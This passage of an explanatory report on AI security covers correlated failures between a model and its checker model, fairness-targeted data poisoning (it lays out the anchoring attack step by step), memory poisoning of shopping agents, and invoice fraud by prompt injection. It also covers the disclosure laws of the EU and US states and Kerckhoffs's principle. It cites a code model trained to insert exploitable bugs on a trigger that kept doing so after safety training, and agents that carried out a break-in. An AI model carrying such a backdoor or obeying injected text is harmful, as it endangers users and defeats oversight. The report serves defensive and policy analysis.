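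Shared errors are especially dangerous when one model checks another's work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a way to measure the danger for models that write software and models that test it. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first model makes a certain mistake on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. If chance failures on any one case are independent, the average chance that a mistake gets through is

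E[*b*(*x*)*t*(*x*)] = E[*b*(*x*)] × E[*t*(*x*)] + Cov(*b*(*x*), *t*(*x*)).

E is the average over all cases. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

The formula also fits an invoice agent with a second model as its reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all false invoices copy the trusted layout. The agent accepts 18% of those, and the reviewer misses 35% of the ones the agent accepts. For other layouts, the figures are 2% and 5%. Both models then miss 6.3% of false invoices with the trusted layout and 0.1% of the rest, an average of 3.2%. Averaging each model's rates first and then multiplying the results, 10% and 20%, would give only 2%.

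Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides the actual rate at which both models fail together by the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. Here it is 1.6. A fraudster who knows about the layout will use it for every invoice, and 6.3% of those invoices will get through, about three times the rate predicted from the averages.

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Using another company's model to review the code may help less than it seems to, because different companies train on much of the same public data. More broadly, Ghanem hypothesizes that models from one family fail together when they write, defend and test the same software, though he says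 nobody has yet measured this directly across all three roles.

Code that compares account numbers would not have either model's bias toward a particular layout, which is another reason to prefer code for simple checks.

### Creating a bias or making it worse

An attacker who finds no useful bias may be able to create one. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) showed that data poisoning can target a system's fairness as well as its accuracy. The paper suggests that an attacker might do this to discredit a government system by making it look discriminatory, or to profit from skewed loan decisions.

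One of their measures is the statistical parity difference, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

SPD = |P(favourable decision | group A) − P(favourable decision | group B)|.

Here is an invented example, with 100 loan applicants in each group.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 60 | 50 | 10 points | 55% |
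| After the attack | 65 | 35 | 30 points | 50% |

The gap has tripled, but a monitor that tracks only the overall rate may classify a five-point fall as normal variation. A more careful attacker could produce the same 30-point gap with 70 and 40 approvals, which would keep the overall rate at 55%.

With only 100 applicants in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap in approval rates between them. A gap may also reflect real differences between the applicants. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore also use the equality of opportunity difference, which compares approval rates only among people who ought to be approved. Neither measure can show whether an attacker caused the gap.

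Their "anchoring" attack targets a classifier, a model that learns a boundary between favourable and unfavourable cases:

1. The attacker picks out real training records that go against the bias he wants: people in the disadvantaged group with favourable labels, and people in the advantaged group with unfavourable ones.
2. He adds fake records that closely resemble these people and belong to the same groups, but have the opposite labels.
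3. When the developer trains the model, the fakes pull the boundary. Similar people in the disadvantaged group now receive more unfavourable decisions, and similar people in the advantaged group receive more favourable ones.

The attacker can choose the real records at random, or choose those with the most similar neighbours so that the fakes affect more people.

In the "influence" attack, the attacker starts with copies of two records, a favourable one from the advantaged group and an unfavourable one from the disadvantaged group. He trains the model, calculates which changes to the fakes would do the most harm, makes them, and repeats the process. He also keeps the fakes within the range that a detector of unusual data would accept. He measures harm as

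accuracy loss + *λ* × fairness loss.

The fairness loss is the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the boundary, so it grows as the model moves one group further to the favourable side. A higher *λ* puts more weight on unfairness.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on German credit records, Broward County criminal defendant records, and a dataset on drug use, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The influence attack worsened the fairness measures the most. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy did that very well but was poor at making the model unfair. A defender who watches for lost accuracy could therefore miss an attack on fairness, particularly an anchoring attack, which tends to reduce accuracy less.

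The experiments used small classifiers trained on tables of data, and the attacker had a lot of power. In some tests the attacker added as many fake records as there were real ones, and the influence attack requires detailed knowledge of the model. The experiments show that the attacks can work, but not how easily someone could carry them out against a bank.

Some later attacks on language models plant a preference for a product or a weakness in one victim's work, rather than a gap between demographic groups. *DrunkAgent* (2025) describes an attack on agents that recommend products and keep memories about them. The attacker wants the agent to favour his product but usually can't access its memories directly, so he corrupts them through the product's public description. He first refines that description on a substitute model.

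Ghanem describes research in which a few crafted files in the training data led a code-writing model to suggest insecure code. The attacker could target a particular project. This counts as algorithmic bias as defined here, because the error depends on whose project it is. Retraining may not remove such a bias. In another experiment he cites, developers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs whenever a trigger appeared, and it kept doing so after safety training.

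### Uneven resistance to attack

A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still be easier to attack through one of them. A small alteration to an input changes a classifier's decision only if the input lies close to the classifier's decision boundary. For example, a driverless car's vision system might recognise adults by a wide margin and children by a narrow one. It might detect both reliably on a clear day, but an attacker would need a smaller alteration to hide a child than an adult.

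An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, even with separate results for each group. Testers would have to attack inputs from both groups and report the attacks' success rate for each. If attacks worked on 5% of 900 pictures of adults and 40% of 100 pictures of children, the combined rate would look low, at 8.5%.

The shopping experiments measured an example in which the bias concerns a product's position on the page rather than a demographic group. For GPT-4o, the experts' recommendation was worth 25.7% of the price when the product came first and 13.1% when it came second. The best-seller claim was worth 16.2% in first position and 10.1% in second. The model's bias toward the first option probably adds to the effect of the claim itself. A test that averaged the two positions would understate what a seller in first position could gain.

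These figures can't be applied to differences between groups of people in face recognition or driving. But the reversal in Gemini's position bias suggests that even careful measurements of those differences would need to be repeated for each new version of a model.

Uneven resistance could affect the invoice agent too. If its developer trained the filter for injected text mostly on English, a fraudster might succeed more often with invoices in Greek. A firm that noticed the pattern might then hold back all bills from Greek suppliers, which could hurt the honest ones.

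### Decisions that become data

An autonomous agent produces many of the records that its developer may later use to train it. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) describes how this can create a reinforcing loop, in which a system labels a group as high-risk, the group receives more scrutiny or fewer opportunities, and the results seem to confirm the label. The account is conceptual, so it doesn't show how quickly a bias would grow, or whether it always would.

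An example shows that it needn't. Suppose domestic and foreign suppliers each send the invoice agent 1,000 bills a month, and 2% of each group's bills contain an error. The agent has time to examine 400 bills closely, and it uses its past records to choose 100 domestic and 300 foreign ones. It finds two domestic errors and six foreign ones, so foreign suppliers now account for 75% of the known errors.

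If the agent divides next month's checks in proportion to the errors it found, it will again examine 100 domestic and 300 foreign bills, and the bias will persist indefinitely even though the suppliers are equally reliable. If it moves 50 checks to the group with more known errors, it will typically find one domestic error and seven foreign ones, and the bias will grow.

The developer could correct this by dividing the errors by the number of checks, which gives 2% for both groups. Choosing checks at random, regardless of past results, would also help to break the loop. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some high-risk systems to limit such loops, and Tallam recommends regular outside audits for the same purpose. Without such measures, more autonomy makes the problem harder to notice, because a clerk who still handled every bill might come across domestic errors that the agent had never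 looked for.

Fraudsters can exploit the loop by posing as domestic suppliers, whose bills the agent seldom examines. A competitor might start such a loop by sending a few faulty invoices in a rival's name. The agent would then examine more of the rival's real bills, find more ordinary errors and delay more payments, even if the attacker did nothing further.

### The dispute over calling bias a vulnerability

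Specialists disagree about whether to treat algorithmic bias as a security problem. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, defines AI security narrowly, as protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against threats. It places bias under AI safety, which deals with unintended harm from a system's operation. According to the paper, a security vulnerability exists from the moment someone codes it and needs a rapid response, while a safety hazard may appear years later as society's expectations change. Judging such a hazard takes ethicists, policymakers and the public as well as engineers.

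In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call algorithmic bias a technical vulnerability. They group it with privacy and misuse under "derivative security", which covers the harm AI systems do to people. On this view, discriminatory treatment is a security failure even when no attacker is involved.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that the line between security and safety often blurs in generative AI, and warn that managing the two in isolation will leave some risks unidentified. They want parallel processes that share information. Still, labeling a problem as one or the other can affect who receives a report, when the public hears about it, and what counts as a fix.

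A security team using the narrow definition might reject a report that the invoice agent is lenient towards invoices in one layout, because nobody has yet shown an attack that exploits this. Under the broad definition, the team might receive every complaint about unequal treatment, including many that its engineers aren't qualified to judge.

The choice also affects when to disclose the flaw. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure makes sense for the layout the agent treats leniently, since announcing the flaw before a fix would help fraudsters. It makes less sense if the agent wrongly holds back foreign suppliers' bills, because those suppliers are already losing money and can't challenge the decisions if nobody tells them about the bias. One skewed model could have both problems, and the best time to publish each may differ.

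A security team usually wants a fix that it can test and declare finished, and some biases allow one. The firm running a shopping agent could show it the same options in several orders and combine the answers, which would largely cancel the advantage an option gets from its position without retraining the model. A gap in approval rates is harder to close, because people have to decide which measure of fairness matters and how large a gap is acceptable. Retraining the model may also introduce a new bias. Exploitable biases don't fit Red Hat's distinction between static vulnerabilities and changing hazards very well, because nobody codes these biases in and an ordinary update can reverse them.

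A more useful test is whether anyone could gain by causing the bias or relying on it. The security team should handle a bias that passes this test without waiting for a real attack, as it would with any other flaw. If the bias also treats people unfairly, the fairness team should receive the report too. The lenient layout would go to the security team, and the delays to foreign suppliers' bills would go to both teams if a competitor could deliberately make them worse.

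## What must developers disclose about architecture, and to whom?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to publish the architecture of their systems. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to describe it in detail, but mostly to officials and business customers. The three American states require developers to publish how they manage risk.

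Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A vendor that sells the invoice agent to a firm is the provider, and the firm is the deployer. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones. Some serve uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Others come under Annex I because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the invoice agent, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

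The American laws apply to developers of "frontier" models. New York's law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review.

| Duty | Architectural detail required | Recipient | Confidentiality | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: documentation of high-risk systems (Article 11, Annex IV) | How software components fit together, design choices, security measures | Authorities and certifying bodies | Article 78 binds officials | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
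| EU: instructions for high-risk systems (Article 13) | None listed | Deployers | None stated in the article | Same dates |
| EU: registration of high-risk systems (Annex VIII) | Short account of the operating logic | The public | Exceptions for some sensitive uses | With the Annex III rules |
| EU: documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53, Annex XI) | Architecture and number of parameters; more for systemic-risk models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Article 78 binds officials | 2 August 2025 |
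| EU: information for firms building on a model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Architecture and number of parameters | Those firms | Developer may protect trade secrets | 2 August 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | None | The public; incident reports go to the state | Developer may redact; incident reports exempt from public-records law | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | None | The public and the state | Developer may redact but must keep the original | 1 January 2027 |
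| Illinois: SB 315 | None reported | The public, the state and auditors | – | Start of 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

In the European Commission's text, *Article 11* requires a provider to write technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, including a description of the architecture "explaining how software components build on or feed into each other", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any third-party models or tools the provider used. The provider must also describe the human oversight and cybersecurity measures, and include signed and dated test reports.

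For an AI agent, the list in Annex IV would cover parts of the model, the harness, the tools and the deployment. But it doesn't name standing instructions, memory or permissions, so how much a provider discloses about the harness depends on how it reads the list. A provider could describe a €5,000 approval limit as a human oversight measure, or leave it out because each customer chooses that setting.

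The documentation is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify products under EU law. But for most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. The codes for notified bodies in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include only biometric systems from that annex. The documentation for a hiring tool may therefore stay with the provider unless an authority asks for it.

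The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the rules, full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used for training and testing, as far as their work requires it. They can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess compliance, and have already exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. An inspector who wants to know whether a system blocks a forbidden action would therefore have to start with the provider's own account of what the code does.

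Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must create. How much they must disclose about architecture will depend largely on that form.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, deployers must get instructions for use that state what the system can do, its accuracy and security in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce either. The list doesn't include architecture, so a company that buys a hiring tool would learn how well the tool resisted attack, but not necessarily how its parts connect.

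Some of this information also reaches the public through an EU database in which providers must register most Annex III systems. According to Osborne Clarke's text of Annex VIII, providers must submit a "basic and concise description" of the system's inputs and operating logic, along with the electronic instructions for use. Those instructions must include known circumstances that affect security, so an attacker could learn more from the database about a system's weaknesses than about its design. Providers don't submit instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

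The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers to build their systems with measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit biased feedback loops, like the one in the invoice agent's checks on foreign suppliers. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its broader requirement that systems resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs seems to cover it. Annex IV requires providers to record their security measures, so an authority can check the record against the system.

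The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems. The rules for Annex I products start on 2 August 2028.

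Even then, they probably won't cover the invoice agent. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, and Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers. The vendor could let the agent pay every bill unsupervised without having to write an Annex IV file. If the same vendor sold a tool that only suggests which job applicants to interview, it would normally need full documentation, although that tool has far less autonomy. A model's autonomy and access to tools are among the Act's criteria for designating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, but that designation adds duties for the model's developer, not the agent's vendor.

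### General-purpose models

The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out which information developers must give to officials, to business customers and to the public.

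Officials can receive the most information. The developer must keep documentation and give it to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. Annex XI requires it to include the architecture, number of parameters (the model's weights), design choices, and details of the training. For systemic-risk models, the developer must add "where applicable" a detailed description of how the software components fit together, a requirement worded almost the same as in Annex IV. This could cover some of the harness, if the developer supplies one.

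Firms that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents. The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* also includes the architecture and number of parameters, along with the maximum size of inputs and how the model can interact with outside software. The invoice agent's vendor is therefore entitled to some information about the architecture of the model it rents. Neither annex specifies how detailed that information must be, and the vendor would learn very little from the name of a general type of network that most language models share. The developer can also withhold trade secrets, and Article 53 has no procedure for a vendor who thinks the developer has withheld too much.

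The public receives only a summary of the content used to train the model. California had a comparable rule before *SB 53*. According to the bill's account of existing law, developers of generative AI must post documentation about their training data on their websites. Neither rule covers how a model's parts work together.

Article 53 exempts developers from preparing documentation for officials or business customers if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. This is the closest the article comes to making architecture public, and developers can choose whether to publish.

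The Act also has transparency duties of a different kind, which took effect in August 2026. Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026) describes disclosure and labelling rules for chatbots, generated content and some systems that recognise emotions. Telling people that they are talking to a machine is useful, but it doesn't reveal how the machine is designed.

### The American states and the White House

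According to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), the United States has no federal law specifically for developers of highly capable AI. Developers must follow state laws and general laws, such as the rules on data breaches.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A developer can supply all of this without explaining how the model works.

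Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage these risks. ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy the reporting duties. The Claude system cards cited earlier, which include success rates for prompt injection, contain much more about security testing than the basic list requires.

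New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a framework covering subjects such as outside evaluation, incident response and the security of model weights. They must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The section on protecting the weights describes part of the deployment layer, but a developer can write it without revealing the model's design. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, on a quarterly schedule under the state's current guidance.

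Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that the law's requirements resemble California's but add independent audits of safety compliance. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could compare a published framework with what the developer actually does, which the public can't do by reading the framework.

These laws leave out most companies that build agents. According to the National Law Review, buying an ordinary AI application doesn't make a business a frontier developer, though a business that fine-tunes or materially modifies a frontier model needs to check more carefully whether it qualifies as one. The invoice agent's vendor, which rents a model and writes its own harness, would probably have no duties under any of the three state laws. The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that smaller companies' models may in future pose significant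 catastrophic risk and need further legislation, but these findings concern models rather than harnesses.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety, which the Associated Press describes as a promise to "self-police". The reported commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but not publishing architecture. The accord is voluntary, so a court couldn't enforce these commitments.

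### China's rules on agents

China introduced rules on autonomous agents in 2026, alongside separate rules on AI services that imitate people. Baker Botts' summary describes duties that vary with risk, safeguards for users' emotional safety, and protections against dependency. It mentions no duty to publish an agent's architecture or file it with the state, but it is too brief to rule one out. China may therefore require more disclosure to officials than the summary suggests.

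### Reporting incidents

Incident-reporting duties can reveal weaknesses that a developer would leave out of a public framework. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must explain in plain terms what happened and why the incident qualifies, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to describe the architecture.

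New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is imminent danger to life, New York too requires disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Even if New York's law had applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, its 72-hour reporting limit wouldn't have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. The limit would have helped only if OpenAI had then waited more than 72 hours to report.

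The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches can include discrimination, so a biased hiring tool could cause a serious incident without an attacker. A single fraudulent payment of €4,900 would probably not count.

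Disclosure rules may not cover incidents during development. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity in the July break-in, so it is unclear how the exclusion would apply to a similar case. California's and New York's laws explicitly cover some internal use. For American companies in general, though, Merken and Scarcella find that a developer who discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has yet lost data, money or safety.

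US securities rules also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. A serious flaw in an agent might never count as material if the company's losses are small.

### What stays secret, and who decides

An attacker who collected everything the laws above require developers to publish about a frontier model would have the developer's account of its risks and safeguards, a summary of its training content, and basic facts about its release and use. For a registered high-risk system, the attacker would have its instructions for use and a short account of its operating logic. The attacker would not have the weights, source code, standing instructions, tool permissions or component diagrams unless the developer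 chose to publish them or someone leaked them.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact what is necessary from their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and their reasons, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York also permits redactions and requires developers to keep the originals for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions later, but no official has to approve a redaction before publication.

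The reason given for a redaction matters because a trade secret isn't necessarily a security secret. An unusual training method, for example, might be valuable to a competitor but useless to a fraudster. Cybersecurity can also justify many redactions, since almost any description of a safeguard might help someone get around it. A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing test result could give either reason, and the public would have only the developer's explanation to judge by.

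Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so the public can't obtain them through an ordinary records request. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

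In the EU, Articles 53 and 74 both require officials who receive the information to keep it confidential under Article 78. The European Commission's text of *Recital 167* says these confidentiality duties should protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, intellectual property, legal proceedings, and public and national security. A trade secret is therefore no reason to leave something out of the authorities' file. It can be a reason to leave something out of the documents for business customers, and the developer initially decides what to omit from those.

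Developers may treat too much of a system as proprietary. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that doing this with basic functions can obstruct the transparency duties in Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act. For example, a provider might refuse to tell a deployer how to interpret a risk score because the scoring method is secret. The deployer needs that explanation, and the provider can usually give it without revealing the formula.

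### HITRUST's opposite instruction

HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, has a requirement that seems to conflict with these laws. To meet it, an organisation must limit the release of specific information about:

- the technical architecture of the whole AI system and of its confidential models
- the algorithms used to create those models
- the data used to train and test them, and any documents the system retrieves to add to prompts
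- tools such as agents and plugins
- safety and security checkpoints
- the teams that develop and support the system

For an agent, limiting technical information applies to the harness as well as the model. HITRUST cites several sources for this approach, including 2021 guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency that recommended reducing the information available about a model. However, an EU law requires developers to document more.

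A company can usually comply with both. HITRUST files the requirement under "Publicly Available Information" and suggests testing compliance by examining documentation the organisation has already released. Giving an architecture description to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential, isn't a public release. Because the requirement uses the word "limits", an organisation can still publish a general description. The requirement applies only where the system uses models whose architecture is confidential to the organisation, so it should not apply to a developer that publishes its model's design under an open licence. HITRUST says it has tried to align its certification with the AI Act's security expectations as closely as it can while they remain undeveloped.

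A model developer that gives its architecture to thousands of business customers under Annex XII can hardly keep it secret unless contracts stop those customers from passing it on. The public frameworks in California and New York also pose a difficulty, because they require some account of safeguards while HITRUST wants specific information about safety checkpoints withheld. A developer could publish that it screens incoming text for injections and blocks unapproved payments, but omit the screening thresholds and exact rules. In California, it could justify the omission as a cybersecurity redaction.

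The EU database leaves less room for this, because the provider has to submit its instructions for use. If those instructions include a warning that accuracy falls on handwritten forms, a HITRUST assessor might consider it too specific, but the provider can't remove it because the law requires it. This probably won't cause many failed certifications, as HITRUST's list covers technical design details and doesn't include known performance limits.

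### Compliance and enforcement so far

Nobody can yet know how well providers of high-risk systems will comply with the EU's documentation rules, since the first deadline is in December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models have a longer record, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. The public also cannot tell whether a developer has good documentation, or any at all, unless the AI Office asks for it and then announces a penalty. The training summary is the only part that outsiders can check for themselves.

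*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence: developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies gain the power to check. A year after the law passed, the state still had to settle how detailed the frameworks should be, how to sort through incident reports, and which companies the policy should cover. The report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its summary mentions no penalties. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

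New York has prepared for enforcement before its law takes effect. It has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and on 17 November 2026 its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit. It has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the regulator review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could provide some of the technical checking that publication alone doesn't.

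The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. New York can separately charge $1,000 a day for some filing failures. Private parties can't sue directly under the RAISE Act, so its enforcement depends on the state.

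New York can also penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. This makes published promises legally binding, but it gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to testing every new model against adaptive attackers risks a fine if it skips one test. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

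## Should a secure system stay secure when its design is known?

Some laws require developers to describe their systems, while a certification rule directs them to limit such descriptions. These policies reflect different views of the value of secrecy, which military cryptographers were already debating in the nineteenth century. Security engineers still use the principle that came out of that debate.

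### A rule against relying on secrecy

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie Militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher "must not require secrecy" and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", as translated in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025). That paper compares computer security's long experience of openness with the newer debate about AI. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "The enemy knows the system being used", which Hall and colleagues call Shannon's maxim.

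A cipher combines a fixed method with a key, a secret that its users can change. Petitcolas states in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that the security of the cipher must lie only in the choice of key, and that everything else counts as public knowledge. A cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet has only 25 useful keys, so an enemy who learns the method can try them all in minutes. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. An enemy who knew the method and tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

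A key is also easy to replace. *The Ideal Cipher* (2019) summarises Kerckhoffs's third rule as saying that users should be able to memorise the key and change it easily. An army that loses a key can pick another the same afternoon, whereas replacing a secret method means inventing a new one and retraining every clerk.

Kerckhoffs wrote that a system must not *need* secrecy ("il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret"). He did not tell designers to publish, though people often quote him as if he had. Under Shannon's maxim, designers likewise assume that the enemy knows the system, which they can do without disclosing it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it functions. They object to secrecy as the main defence because it gives the owner a false sense of security, and they argue that habitual secrecy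 weakens designs over time. Cryptographers combine openness with secrecy. The US standards institute, NIST, chooses ciphers through competitions in which every candidate must be fully public, and companies then use the winners in products whose wider design stays secret.

A firm can apply the principle to its invoice agent by assuming that the fraudster has read every rule. Code that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier records still stops him from redirecting money. A filter that looks for a secret list of suspicious phrases no longer works, because he will avoid them. The €5,000 approval limit protects the firm only partly, since he will bill €4,900, but it still caps what he can take with one invoice.

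### Why openness might make no difference

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether publishing a design helps or hurts security, because real systems have flaws that both attackers and defenders search for. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) used mathematics from the study of software reliability to argue that publishing the design makes no difference under ideal conditions.

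Let *E*ᵢ be the rate at which random testing hits flaw *i*. If testers repair each flaw as soon as they find it, the chance that flaw *i* is still there after *t* hours of testing is exp(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Adding up the flaws that remain gives the rate at which further testing finds new ones:

Σᵢ *E*ᵢ exp(−*E*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*.

*K* depends on the quality of the original code. (The sum in the main text of Anderson's paper omits the first *E*ᵢ, which his appendix includes.) With testing, the chance that any single flaw survives falls exponentially, but the total failure rate falls much more slowly, because testing removes the flaws that are easy to find first and leaves the hard ones. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, a system needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it runs 10,000 hours between failures.

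Suppose that hiding the source code makes flaws λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code but the attackers don't, attackers find flaws at a rate of only *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers lacked the code too, their *t* hours of testing were only as effective as *t*/λ hours with it. Attackers then have λ times as much to find but are λ times slower at finding it, so λ cancels and the rate is *K*/*t* again. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

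His model uses the same λ for both sides. It extends easily to the case where opening a design helps them unequally, which his paper doesn't work out. If openness makes the attackers' search *a* times as effective and the defenders' search *d* times as effective, the defenders have done the equivalent of *dt* hours of testing, and attackers find flaws at the rate

(*a*/*d*) × *K*/*t*.

The following numbers are invented, and take *K* as 1 and *t* as 10,000 hours.

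| Effect of opening the design | *a* | *d* | Rate compared with a closed design | Attackers find a flaw about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain equally | 5 | 5 | The same | 10,000 hours |
| Attackers gain more | 5 | 2 | 2.5 times | 4,000 hours |
| Defenders gain more | 2 | 5 | 0.4 times | 25,000 hours |

Publishing a design can therefore make attackers five times as effective and still leave the system as safe as before. Evidence that attackers gain from seeing a design doesn't show that disclosure is harmful unless somebody also measures what defenders gain.

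The formula also covers disclosure to an auditor alone. Attackers learn nothing, so *a* stays at 1 and any rise in *d* is a benefit, though possibly a small one. If the auditor does a tenth of all the testing and becomes five times as effective, *d* rises to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and attackers find flaws about 29% more slowly. Anderson makes a similar point about staff who test a product with the source code before tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the code. Even if the code made the staff 100 times as effective, the outsiders' effort would soon outweigh theirs. An agent with few outside testers would gain much more from a good auditor.

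### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson assumed that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He didn't think real systems meet these conditions, and he wanted to draw attention to the ways they depart from them.

Flaws are seldom repaired immediately. Anderson cites one account that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. In an earlier version of his argument, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he recalls giving a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw. The vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. Customers also put off installing repairs that might stop a critical system from working. When he wrote, most attacks over networks used flaws for which a repair already existed.

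Years in service are a poor measure of *t* if nobody is looking for flaws. Banks used special processors for about two decades to protect cash-machine PINs, and few people outside the payment industry looked at the design. This obscurity delayed testing without reducing the number of flaws. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one made the next easier to find.

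Openness might also change *K*, because programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully. In the early 2000s Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If reliability depended only on how many users tested a system, Windows should have been far more reliable. Anderson infers that Linux compensated for having fewer users with better code or more effective testing. The comparison is rough, since the number of reported flaws depends on who looks and who reports, but it suggests that these effects can be as large as λ.

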